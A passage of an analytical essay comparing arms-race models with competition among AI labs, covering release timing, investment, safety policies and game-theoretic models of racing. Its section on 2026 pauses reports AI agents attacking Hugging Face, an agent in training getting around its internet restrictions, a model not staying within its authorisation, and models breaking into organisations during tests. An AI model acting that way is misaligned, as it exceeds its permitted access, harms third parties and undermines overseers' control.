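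Wohlstetter agreed that bureaucratic politics mattered, but denied that it explained a spiral. Other departments compete for the same money, and some officials have the job of cutting budgets. He also thought that bureaucracies were known for being slow and resistant to change, which makes them an unlikely cause of runaway growth or constant innovation. His objection is strongest against the claim that domestic pressure always raises spending. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that domestic institutions determine how quickly spending changes, and the persistence that Smith and colleagues found in Greece and Turkey supports it.

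Domestic and foreign causes can also work together. In the speech that made action and reaction famous, McNamara complained of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, the pressure to buy any weapon that worked, in numbers far beyond what was prudent. A military service that wants a new weapon has to justify it, and a rival's programme is the obvious justification. The rival's actions may then determine which of the service's proposals succeed. A combination of foreign and domestic causes could also explain Greek spending after 1974. The Cyprus crisis may have pushed it up, and inertia may have kept it high for five years after Turkish spending had fallen.

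## Do AI labs respond to each other's releases?

When a rival releases a strong new model, an AI lab can release its own next model sooner, spend more on research or lower its safety standards. A lab can do any one of these without the others, though people often describe them together as a single race. For instance, it might launch a finished model a week early without buying more chips or skipping a test. Training a large model takes months, so a lab that responds within days can have changed only the launch date and perhaps the final testing.

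The choice of model depends on whether labs respond to each other by changing their release dates, their investment or their safety work. If x and y in Richardson's equations stand for computing power or research spending, the equations apply only if labs react to each other in how much they invest. The model by Armstrong and colleagues concerns safety standards, and proof that labs hurry their launches would not show that they cut safety work.

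### Release dates

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index and records which model has the highest score at any time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Such rapid turnover can happen without labs reacting to each other. If four labs improve equally fast and ignore each other, the new leader will still come from a different lab than the old one about three times in four. Many changes of leader were also between models from the same lab. Three of the six longest leads ended when OpenAI replaced its own model (o1-mini with o1, o3-pro with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro). Together, o1-mini and o1 kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the index as a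 change of leader, even one smaller than the margin of error.

Releases that come close together are more suggestive of a response, but they also happen by chance. Suppose a lab's rivals make a total of 24 major releases a year, at random times. The expected number in any seven days is 24 × 7/365, or 0.46, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37 percent. A rival's release would therefore follow more than a third of the lab's releases within a week, even if no lab was responding to another.

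| Rivals' releases per year | Chance of one within 3 days | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9% | 21% | 37% | 63% |
| 24 | 18% | 37% | 60% | 86% |
| 48 | 33% | 60% | 84% | 98% |

An analyst who counts small models as well as flagships could easily move from the second row to the third, where a rival's release comes within a week most of the time.

Epoch's table lists seven Claude models that Anthropic released between August 2025 and April 2026. For four of them, OpenAI or Google released a model the same day or within the next seven days. GPT-5 came two days after Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro two days after Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7. If rivals released 24 models a year at random times, there would be at least four such cases out of seven 23 percent of the time.

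Small decisions change that figure a lot. Epoch dates GPT-5 Pro to 7 October, eight days after Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model's identifier contains the date 6 October. With the earlier date, there are five cases and the probability falls to 7 percent. If the same-day launch is left out instead, on the grounds that no lab can prepare a launch in a few hours, there are three cases and the probability rises to 51 percent.

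Two closely timed pairs of releases attracted attention in 2026. In July, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) mentions speculation that US labs keep trained models in reserve to answer rivals' releases, but notes that no public evidence confirms it. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st (9to5Mac), and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd (AFP). At a rate of 24 releases a year, about 12 percent of releases would be followed by a rival's within two days by chance. OpenAI had also been discussing Astra's risks in public since early August, so at most it adjusted the release date in response to Anthropic.

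Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models why releases should cluster. A system becomes better and safer the longer a firm works on it, but the first firm to release takes the larger share of the market. If that share is 70 percent, a firm without rivals would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), while two competing firms would both release at 0.38, when the system has reached less than a third of its potential quality. Qi sees the most striking confirmation in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Qi says these releases came within six days, but the dates in the paper run from the 12th to the 24th. Four labs that each made eight releases a year at random times would all release within 12 days of each other about once every two and a half years.

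The theory itself also has a problem, because a firm that knows when its rival will release can earn more by waiting. With Qi's numbers, if the rival releases at time 0.38, the firm earns about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and taking a smaller share with a much better product. The slower firm does wait in Qi's own version with unequal firms. On this reasoning, one lab releases early and the other much later, so close releases would be evidence against the model.

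### A better test of timing

No published statistical study seems to examine whether frontier labs time their releases in response to each other. The nearest is *Racing to Release* (2026), which covers models that developers adapted from existing open ones and posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Models received less recognition if they took longer to appear or had more competitors close by. This suggests that speed is rewarded, but not that developers react to particular rivals.

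Data for a study of the labs already exist. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* uses a dataset of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives announcement dates for 47 major models, including Chinese ones.

A researcher would first have to decide which date counts as a model's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, when people can use it online, when its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) become available, and when particular groups can run it. Kimi K3's weights became available eleven days after its announcement and online launch. Claude Opus 5 came out between those two dates, so whether it preceded or followed Kimi K3 depends on which date the researcher uses.

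A hazard rate can describe releases as well as disasters. The chance per day that a lab releases a major model could take the form

h(s) × e^(βR + γZ)

Here h(s) is the lab's normal daily chance of a release s days after its last one. R is 1 if a rival has made a major release in the past 14 days and 0 if not, and Z stands for everything else that might affect the date. β corresponds to Richardson's reaction coefficient. If the normal chance is 2 percent a day and β is 0.41, a rival's release raises it to 3 percent, and the chance of a release within 14 days rises from 25 to 35 percent. A negative β would mean that labs hold back after a rival's launch, perhaps to avoid competing for press coverage or to improve a model that now looks weak.

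The controls in Z matter most, because of the identification problem that also affects studies of military budgets. Labs that receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter will tend to finish training at about the same time. They may also launch around the same conferences, and a published research method lets them all make the same advance at once. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers who direct research towards whatever they believe the benchmarks reward, so a popular new benchmark could lead several labs to work on the same problem. Conference dates are public, but labs rarely disclose chip deliveries, so a researcher would have to estimate them from suppliers' shipments.

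Even a lab with no rivals may release in bursts. *Real Option AI* (2025) derives long quiet spells and sudden jumps from a firm's concern for its reputation and the difficulty of reversing large changes. Randomly timed releases are therefore too simple a benchmark. An event study could instead shift each lab's entire calendar by a random number of weeks, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often different labs' releases fall close together. This preserves the spacing of each lab's releases but breaks any link with its rivals. It also breaks any link with shared events, so the controls would still be necessary. The researcher could also test whether a rival's release in the next fortnight predicts a lab's release today. If it does, the labs are either anticipating each other or responding to something they share.

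The test needs a lot of data. If reactions raised the share of releases soon followed by a rival's from 37 to 50 percent, a simple comparison would need about 110 releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if releases come in clusters, because the same cluster would be counted several times. GovAI's dataset has enough models, at 375, but it spans eight years in which the industry changed greatly, and many of the models are unlikely to have worried any rival.

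A disruption to one lab that was unrelated to its competitors would be more informative. Researchers can create such a disruption in an experiment with human players, but for companies they have to rely on outside events. GovAI mentions a possible case in 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable and Mythos models. If competitors then took longer to release their own models in the affected markets, it would be hard to attribute the delay to chips or conferences. Researchers couldn't reliably estimate a coefficient from one such case, but they might be able to from several.

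### Investment

The best direct evidence that labs adjust their spending in response to rivals comes from inside OpenAI. Qi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. OpenAI named its rival as the reason, and no regression can show a lab's reasons. However, moving staff between products does not show that the company spent more in total. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, too soon for the extra resources to have done much more than help finish it.

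Several economists have studied how share prices respond to model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that shares of companies more exposed to AI did better than those of less exposed companies around 29 releases by five leading developers. The difference was much smaller around 36 releases by other developers. Such studies measure what investors expect rather than what labs do.

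After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value between 24 and 27 January because investors thought that AI would need fewer chips. But Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue instead rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026. Around Kimi K3's release in July 2026, two other Chinese labs had the largest losses in Taboga's comparison, Zhipu AI at 35 percent and MiniMax at 17 percent. Taboga does not attribute any of these price changes to the releases, because companies also reported earnings in both periods and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed during the second.

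Rising chip sales could mean that R1 frightened American labs into spending more, but labs that ignored each other would also have bought more chips to serve rapidly growing demand. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers, rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) between January 2025 and July 2026. A regression of one lab's spending on another's would therefore have to control for demand, much as studies of arms races control for national income.

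Some reactions are too slow for an event study to detect. Taboga counts the free models that American companies released after R1 as part of their response. OpenAI released its own in August 2025, more than six months after R1, when many other things might have prompted the release.

### Safety standards

Some written policies on safety standards explicitly mention competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. When it announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more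 protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which commits OpenAI to consider a reaction. The clause resembles the strategy of a player in a coordination game who is careful as long as the rival is. It could discourage a rival from cutting corners by reducing the advantage the rival would gain. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to relax its rules when somebody else behaves badly, which is when an additional dangerous system may do the most harm.

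How far standards could fall depends on the final condition. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's safeguards, OpenAI can lower its safeguards towards a careless competitor's but must keep them stronger. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 9 and a rival drops to 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 but no lower. A rival with the same clause could not cite OpenAI's move to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. OpenAI would therefore have reacted to its rival without starting a downward spiral, provided that both companies measured safeguards in the same way.

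The clause lasted a long time by industry standards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The clause is evidence that OpenAI was willing to react to other labs' releases, but there is no public record of the company invoking it.

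Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Frontier labs seldom have such a lead. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 on Epoch's index, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

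The revision is good evidence that Anthropic took its rivals into account, because the company said so. Qi goes further and treats it as proof that competition destroys voluntary commitments. The revision does not show which game the labs are playing, because the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game differ only in what a player does when its rival stops. The only evidence of what the labs would do then is their own statements that they would pause if others did.

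Evidence on what labs do in practice is thinner. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Qi cites industry sources who said that managers overruled employees' requests for delay. These accounts fit a model in which labs give up safety for speed, but a shorter review isn't necessarily a weaker one. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests backed by deeper reviews, and automation would save time even for a company with no competitors. To tell whether competition had weakened the reviews, an outsider would need to know which tests, if any, the lab dropped, how many problems the remaining ones missed and whether the changes followed rivals' launches.

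### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several labs slowed down without waiting for the others. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a further pause after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

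Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* more easily, since a firm in that model can have reason to stop even if its rival does not. They also fit the kind of private risk that Han and colleagues study, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces its own lawsuits, angry customers and government investigations. Shelving a model that exceeds its instructions may simply be quality control. The pauses were partial and mostly short,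 so they provide little evidence about whether a lab would give up months of progress.

OpenAI's pauses come close to the outside disruption that a good test requires, because accidents caused them, rather than a rival's progress. If labs adjust to each other's pace, its competitors should have slowed down too. Yet Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Both companies must have prepared these models well before then, so a reaction might not show up in launch dates for months. Anthropic's own pause in August looks more like a response to OpenAI's, but Anthropic had disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which was enough reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did.

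A lab may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to competitors. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose new system helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. If everyone receives it at once, attackers have the advantage, because a defender must write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Giving defenders early access reduces this advantage, and the lab chooses how long to wait by weighing this benefit against the drawbacks of a later public release. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

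This model has no rival lab. Adding one would raise the cost of waiting if customers could go elsewhere in the meantime. If labs published in advance how long defenders would have early access, outsiders could see whether labs shortened that period when a rival released a comparable system.

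## Two countries, two choices: prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what a rival does in the meantime. The simplest way to study this is a game with two players and two choices each. Abraham and colleagues at RAND built one in which two countries each choose between a baseline programme for developing AGI and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice.

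### How the payoffs determine the game

The model has four parameters:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline programme wins against a rival that accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

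If both countries choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first.

If country 2 stays at baseline, country 1 expects 0.5A + 0.5B from staying at baseline too and (1 − x)A + xB − c from accelerating. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. The first term is the value of speed, the increase in its chance of winning, 0.5 − x, multiplied by the first-mover advantage, A − B.

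If country 2 accelerates, both countries bear the cost c whatever country 1 does, so c no longer affects its choice. By accelerating too, country 1 raises its chance of winning from x to 0.5 and gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating is therefore always the best response to a rival that accelerates. The type of game depends only on the best response to a rival at baseline:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
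- If it is smaller than c, the game is a coordination game.

Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The value of speed is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Each cell below shows country 1's payoff followed by country 2's. With c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| c = 1 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

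With c = 2, they are in a coordination game:

| c = 2 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

In this model, a prisoner's dilemma arises only when the danger is fairly mild. When both countries accelerate, each loses c compared with mutual restraint, and c is less than 1.6 in any prisoner's dilemma with these numbers. The worst results occur in the coordination game. If c is 20, each country gets −14 when both accelerate, even though neither would have had a reason to abandon mutual restraint.

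A country in a coordination game also has to decide how far to trust its rival. Accelerating gains it 1.6 whatever the rival does, but adds the cost c only if the rival holds back. Staying at baseline is therefore better if the probability that the rival holds back is greater than 1.6/c. The greater the danger, the less trust a country needs before it holds back. It has to be more than 80 percent sure of its rival if c = 2, but only more than 10 percent sure if c = 16.

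Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and benefits. If their views differ, one optimistic government is enough to start the race. For example, if country 1 believes that c is 1 and country 2 believes that it is 2, country 1 accelerates whatever country 2 does. Country 2, if it realises this, accelerates as well.

The assumptions about c matter even more. Both countries bear this cost even if the careful one wins, and it is no larger when both accelerate than when only one does. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so that c arises only if an accelerating country wins. With the same values of A, B and x, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below about 2.3 and a coordination game if c is between about 2.3 and 5.3. Above that range, staying at baseline is best whatever the rival does.

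Alternatively, suppose the first country to accelerate creates a cost of 1 and the second adds another 2. Each country then gets 6.6 by accelerating alone, 6 if both hold back, 3.4 by holding back alone and 3 if both accelerate. This is chicken, a game in which each player most wants to take the risk alone but would rather give way than have both take it. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, and it cannot arise in their model as long as c is positive. That result depends on the fixed cost, one of the assumptions they say future work could change.

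### When the choice is repeated

Governments can revise their programmes, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round and the race goes on. Each country then receives an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. This return is C if both countries are at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E. On average, there are p/(1 − p) rounds without AGI, or nine if p is 0.9.

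If each country must keep to one programme until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (C − F) × p/(1 − p)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the left side of the inequality is 0.6. With p = 0.9, restraint holds if accelerating alone reduces a country's interim return by more than about 0.07 per round.

Countries that can change course can also threaten each other. In a strategy known as the grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If we ignore interim returns and keep c at 1, restraint is worth 6. A country that cheats gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, because both countries then race. If p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in that round, cheating is worth 6.6 − 1.6p on average. This is less than 6 when p is above 0.375, so the threat deters cheating as long as the chance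 that AGI arrives in that round is below 62.5 percent.

Because AGI arrives only once, retaliation can hurt a cheating country only if that country has failed to win the race. The threat is also weaker if cheating is easy to hide. With p = 0.9, a country gains by cheating if it can accelerate unnoticed for ten rounds, but does slightly better not to cheat if it can stay unnoticed for only nine. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation needs ways to verify what each country is doing.

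They also assume that p stays constant, although each advance may make AGI more likely. If both countries know that the threat will stop working after a certain date because AGI will be too close, restraint in a prisoner's dilemma unravels from that date back to the start, as it does when players know which round is the last.

Interim returns can strengthen or weaken restraint. If careful development pays better in the meantime (C > D), a country that sets off a race loses C − D in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, this loss outweighs everything else. But companies that release faster may earn more (D > C). If D exceeds C by 0.2 and p is 0.9, mutual racing brings in an extra 1.8 on average, more than the cost of 1. Both countries would then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock.

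### The same matrices in the Cold War

Political scientists used these games to classify arms races decades earlier. Snyder's 1971 article compared the prisoner's dilemma with chicken. Schelling used payoff matrices more informally, as an aid to reasoning. Others added deadlock and the stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. The games differ in how each country ranks the four possible outcomes.

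| Game | Each country's ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | arm alone; neither arms; both arm; hold back alone |
| Chicken | arm alone; neither arms; hold back alone; both arm |
| Stag hunt | neither arms; arm alone; both arm; hold back alone |
| Deadlock | arm alone; both arm; neither arms; hold back alone |

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that cooperation is more likely when a country gains little by exploiting its rival and loses little by being exploited, and when mutual cooperation is valuable and mutual hostility harmful. In the RAND model, a smaller first-mover advantage reduces both the gain from accelerating alone and the loss from holding back alone. A larger c makes mutual hostility more harmful.

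Jervis also thought the dilemma was milder when defence had the advantage. His concern about weapons that nobody can identify as defensive also applies to AI, because baseline and accelerated programmes differ mainly in how much work goes into reducing risk and may look much the same from outside. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as a condition for strategies based on reciprocity.

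Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways of slowing an arms race. It examined how well each works under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty, such as deliberate deception, poor intelligence and problems of control. The RAND model leaves out these kinds of uncertainty. Its governments can always direct their companies, whereas a real government might promise restraint and then fail to impose it on its own laboratories.

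Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, used the preferences implied by Richardson-type models to work out the equilibria of all four games in the table.

In a simplified arms-race model, the size of a country's grievance can determine which game it plays. Suppose each country wants half as many arms as its rival has, plus a grievance term g, but can hold only 2 or 6 units and picks whichever is closer to what it wants. If g is 2, it wants 3 units against a rival with 2 and 5 units against a rival with 6, so it matches its rival, as in a coordination game. If g is 4, it wants 5 or 7 units and always picks 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma if the rival's arms do enough harm that both countries would be better off with 2 units each, and deadlock if not. Chicken would need a negative reaction coefficient instead of one half, so that each country chose fewer arms when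 its rival chose more.

In this example, a stronger reaction widens the range of grievances that produce a coordination game. A country in a prisoner's dilemma arms whatever its rival does, so it does not react to the rival's choice. McNamara's claim that one superpower's build-up triggers the other's therefore fits a coordination game better, even though people often describe arms races as prisoner's dilemmas.

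Other scholars doubted that such small games were useful. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements. According to Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races*, adding even a third state makes the problem far harder, although all the states may still have reason to pause if a coalition of some of them would benefit from pausing. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that prisoner's dilemma models give states no option to use the weapons they build. The RAND model also lacks this option, because the game ends when AGI arrives.

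### Which game describes AI?

Some people who expect a race think AGI leaves no such option in reality. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that making AGI is the same as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 percent. The post also quotes a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that a country a few months behind might never catch up, and that any arms-control agreement would therefore be extremely unstable in a close race. In the RAND model's terms, both writers believe A − B is very large.

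How fast the laboratories are moving cannot settle the dispute, because players race both in a prisoner's dilemma and in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game. The laboratories may be racing without good reason. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

**How the danger compares with the prize.** The 2026 post replies to Ash with a model in which restraint means building nothing, for a payoff of 0. If winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and q is the chance that the winner loses control of its system, then building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this is positive, which requires q to be below W/(W + D), and a stag hunt when q is above that threshold. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom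 is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

Grace had made a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), using invented numbers. Building costs 1, doom costs everyone 10, and a lone builder that avoids doom takes 10 from its rival. If the chance of doom is 50 percent, a player gets −1 if it alone builds, −10 if only its rival builds, −6 if both build and 0 if neither does, so each does best to match the other. With the same costs and gains, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45 percent, and holding back is always best if it is above 90 percent. The gap between her 45 percent and the post's 10 percent comes entirely from different assumptions about the stakes.

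Readers of the post questioned those assumptions. One suggested that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom, and that an ageing leader might see fast progress as a chance to escape death. A high enough value for W makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again at almost any level of risk.

The post is also right that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust a player needs. If winning is worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, with a 20 percent chance of doom, a player should hold back when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −50 instead, it has to be more than 71 percent sure. Someone as worried about losing as Aschenbrenner could accept that the game is a stag hunt and still race.

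In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to develop AGI would be able to dominate the others. It might need a long lead to do so, and rivals could shorten that lead by stealing the model, imitating it or sabotaging the project. In the RAND example with c = 1, raising the loser's payoff from 2 to 6 would cut the value of speed from 1.6 to 0.8 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing increases several dangers, including preventive war and nuclear instability, which would raise c. They concede that rapidly self-improving AI could produce a long lead, but argue that humans would then be more likely to lose control of it.

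A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that if a rival builds a misaligned AI, one that does not act as its makers intend, everyone loses, including those who held back. Holding back alone therefore gives no protection. The fixed cost in the RAND model is based on this reasoning, which is also the best reply to anyone who recommends unilateral restraint.

The reply fails if each additional system adds its own danger. The 2026 post's author says in a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing can be best whatever the rival does. If the payoffs are again 10, −10 and −90, and each system has the same independent chance of causing doom, the game is a coordination game only when that chance is between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, a player does better to hold back even if its rival is building.

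Grace adds that a player can make its rival safer. In one of her models, unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of a player's safety work also benefits the rival. The player does best to work only on safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. Her friends replied that the rival might ignore the player's safety research or have worse values. Grace says that the models are probably not very good and that plausible changes to the parameters change the answer.

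Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. To reflect their arguments about the dangers of racing and the value of winning, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country should race if there is any chance that its rival will.

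Their case therefore also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 50 percent chance if the country races. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Such influence requires rivals to observe each other's programmes and have time to respond, which is impossible in the basic RAND model because the countries choose simultaneously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. This argument is weakest against Ash's fear of a rival that builds in secret, since a country cannot influence a rival that has already decided to cheat.

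## Giving up safety for speed: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model and its successors

The countries in the RAND game either accelerate or hold back, but most safety decisions are matters of degree. A laboratory can test a new system for a week or a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Armstrong and colleagues built their model around the choice of how much safety to give up for speed. They issued it as a technical report in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016, and most later work on this tradeoff starts from it.

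### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team builds an AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

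Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a larger µ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. A weak team can seldom win by dropping precautions if µ is 10, but almost any team can overtake any other if µ is 0.1. The race resembles an auction in which teams bid by giving up safety, and only the winner's safety cuts create risk.

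In one case of the model, two teams compete with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If both teams choose the same level of safety, s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01/1.5, or 0.0067. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.0067s. But if it wins, which happens half the time, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005 on average. The gain equals the loss when s is 0.75.

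Both teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With n teams, each chooses µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each team's safety in the same example is half its capability. Weaker teams choose less safety because they seldom win, so their safety cuts seldom lead to disaster, yet those cuts raise their chance of winning by as much as they would a strong team's. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.75, which is what every team chose when no team knew even its own capability. The average chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

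If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The leader keeps as much safety as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is greater than e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.4.

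The table shows the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams, and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Teams know neither | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Public information makes a lopsided race harmless and a close race between strong teams much more dangerous. In this example the two effects nearly cancel out, so public information is only slightly more dangerous than private. The difference widens as capability becomes more important (as µ grows). With private information, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which has a probability that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, a high risk requires only that the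 top two teams are close, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

All this information is about capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, being able to see whether a rival has stopped limits the race.

### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

Each row below changes one number in the example and gives the average chance of disaster.

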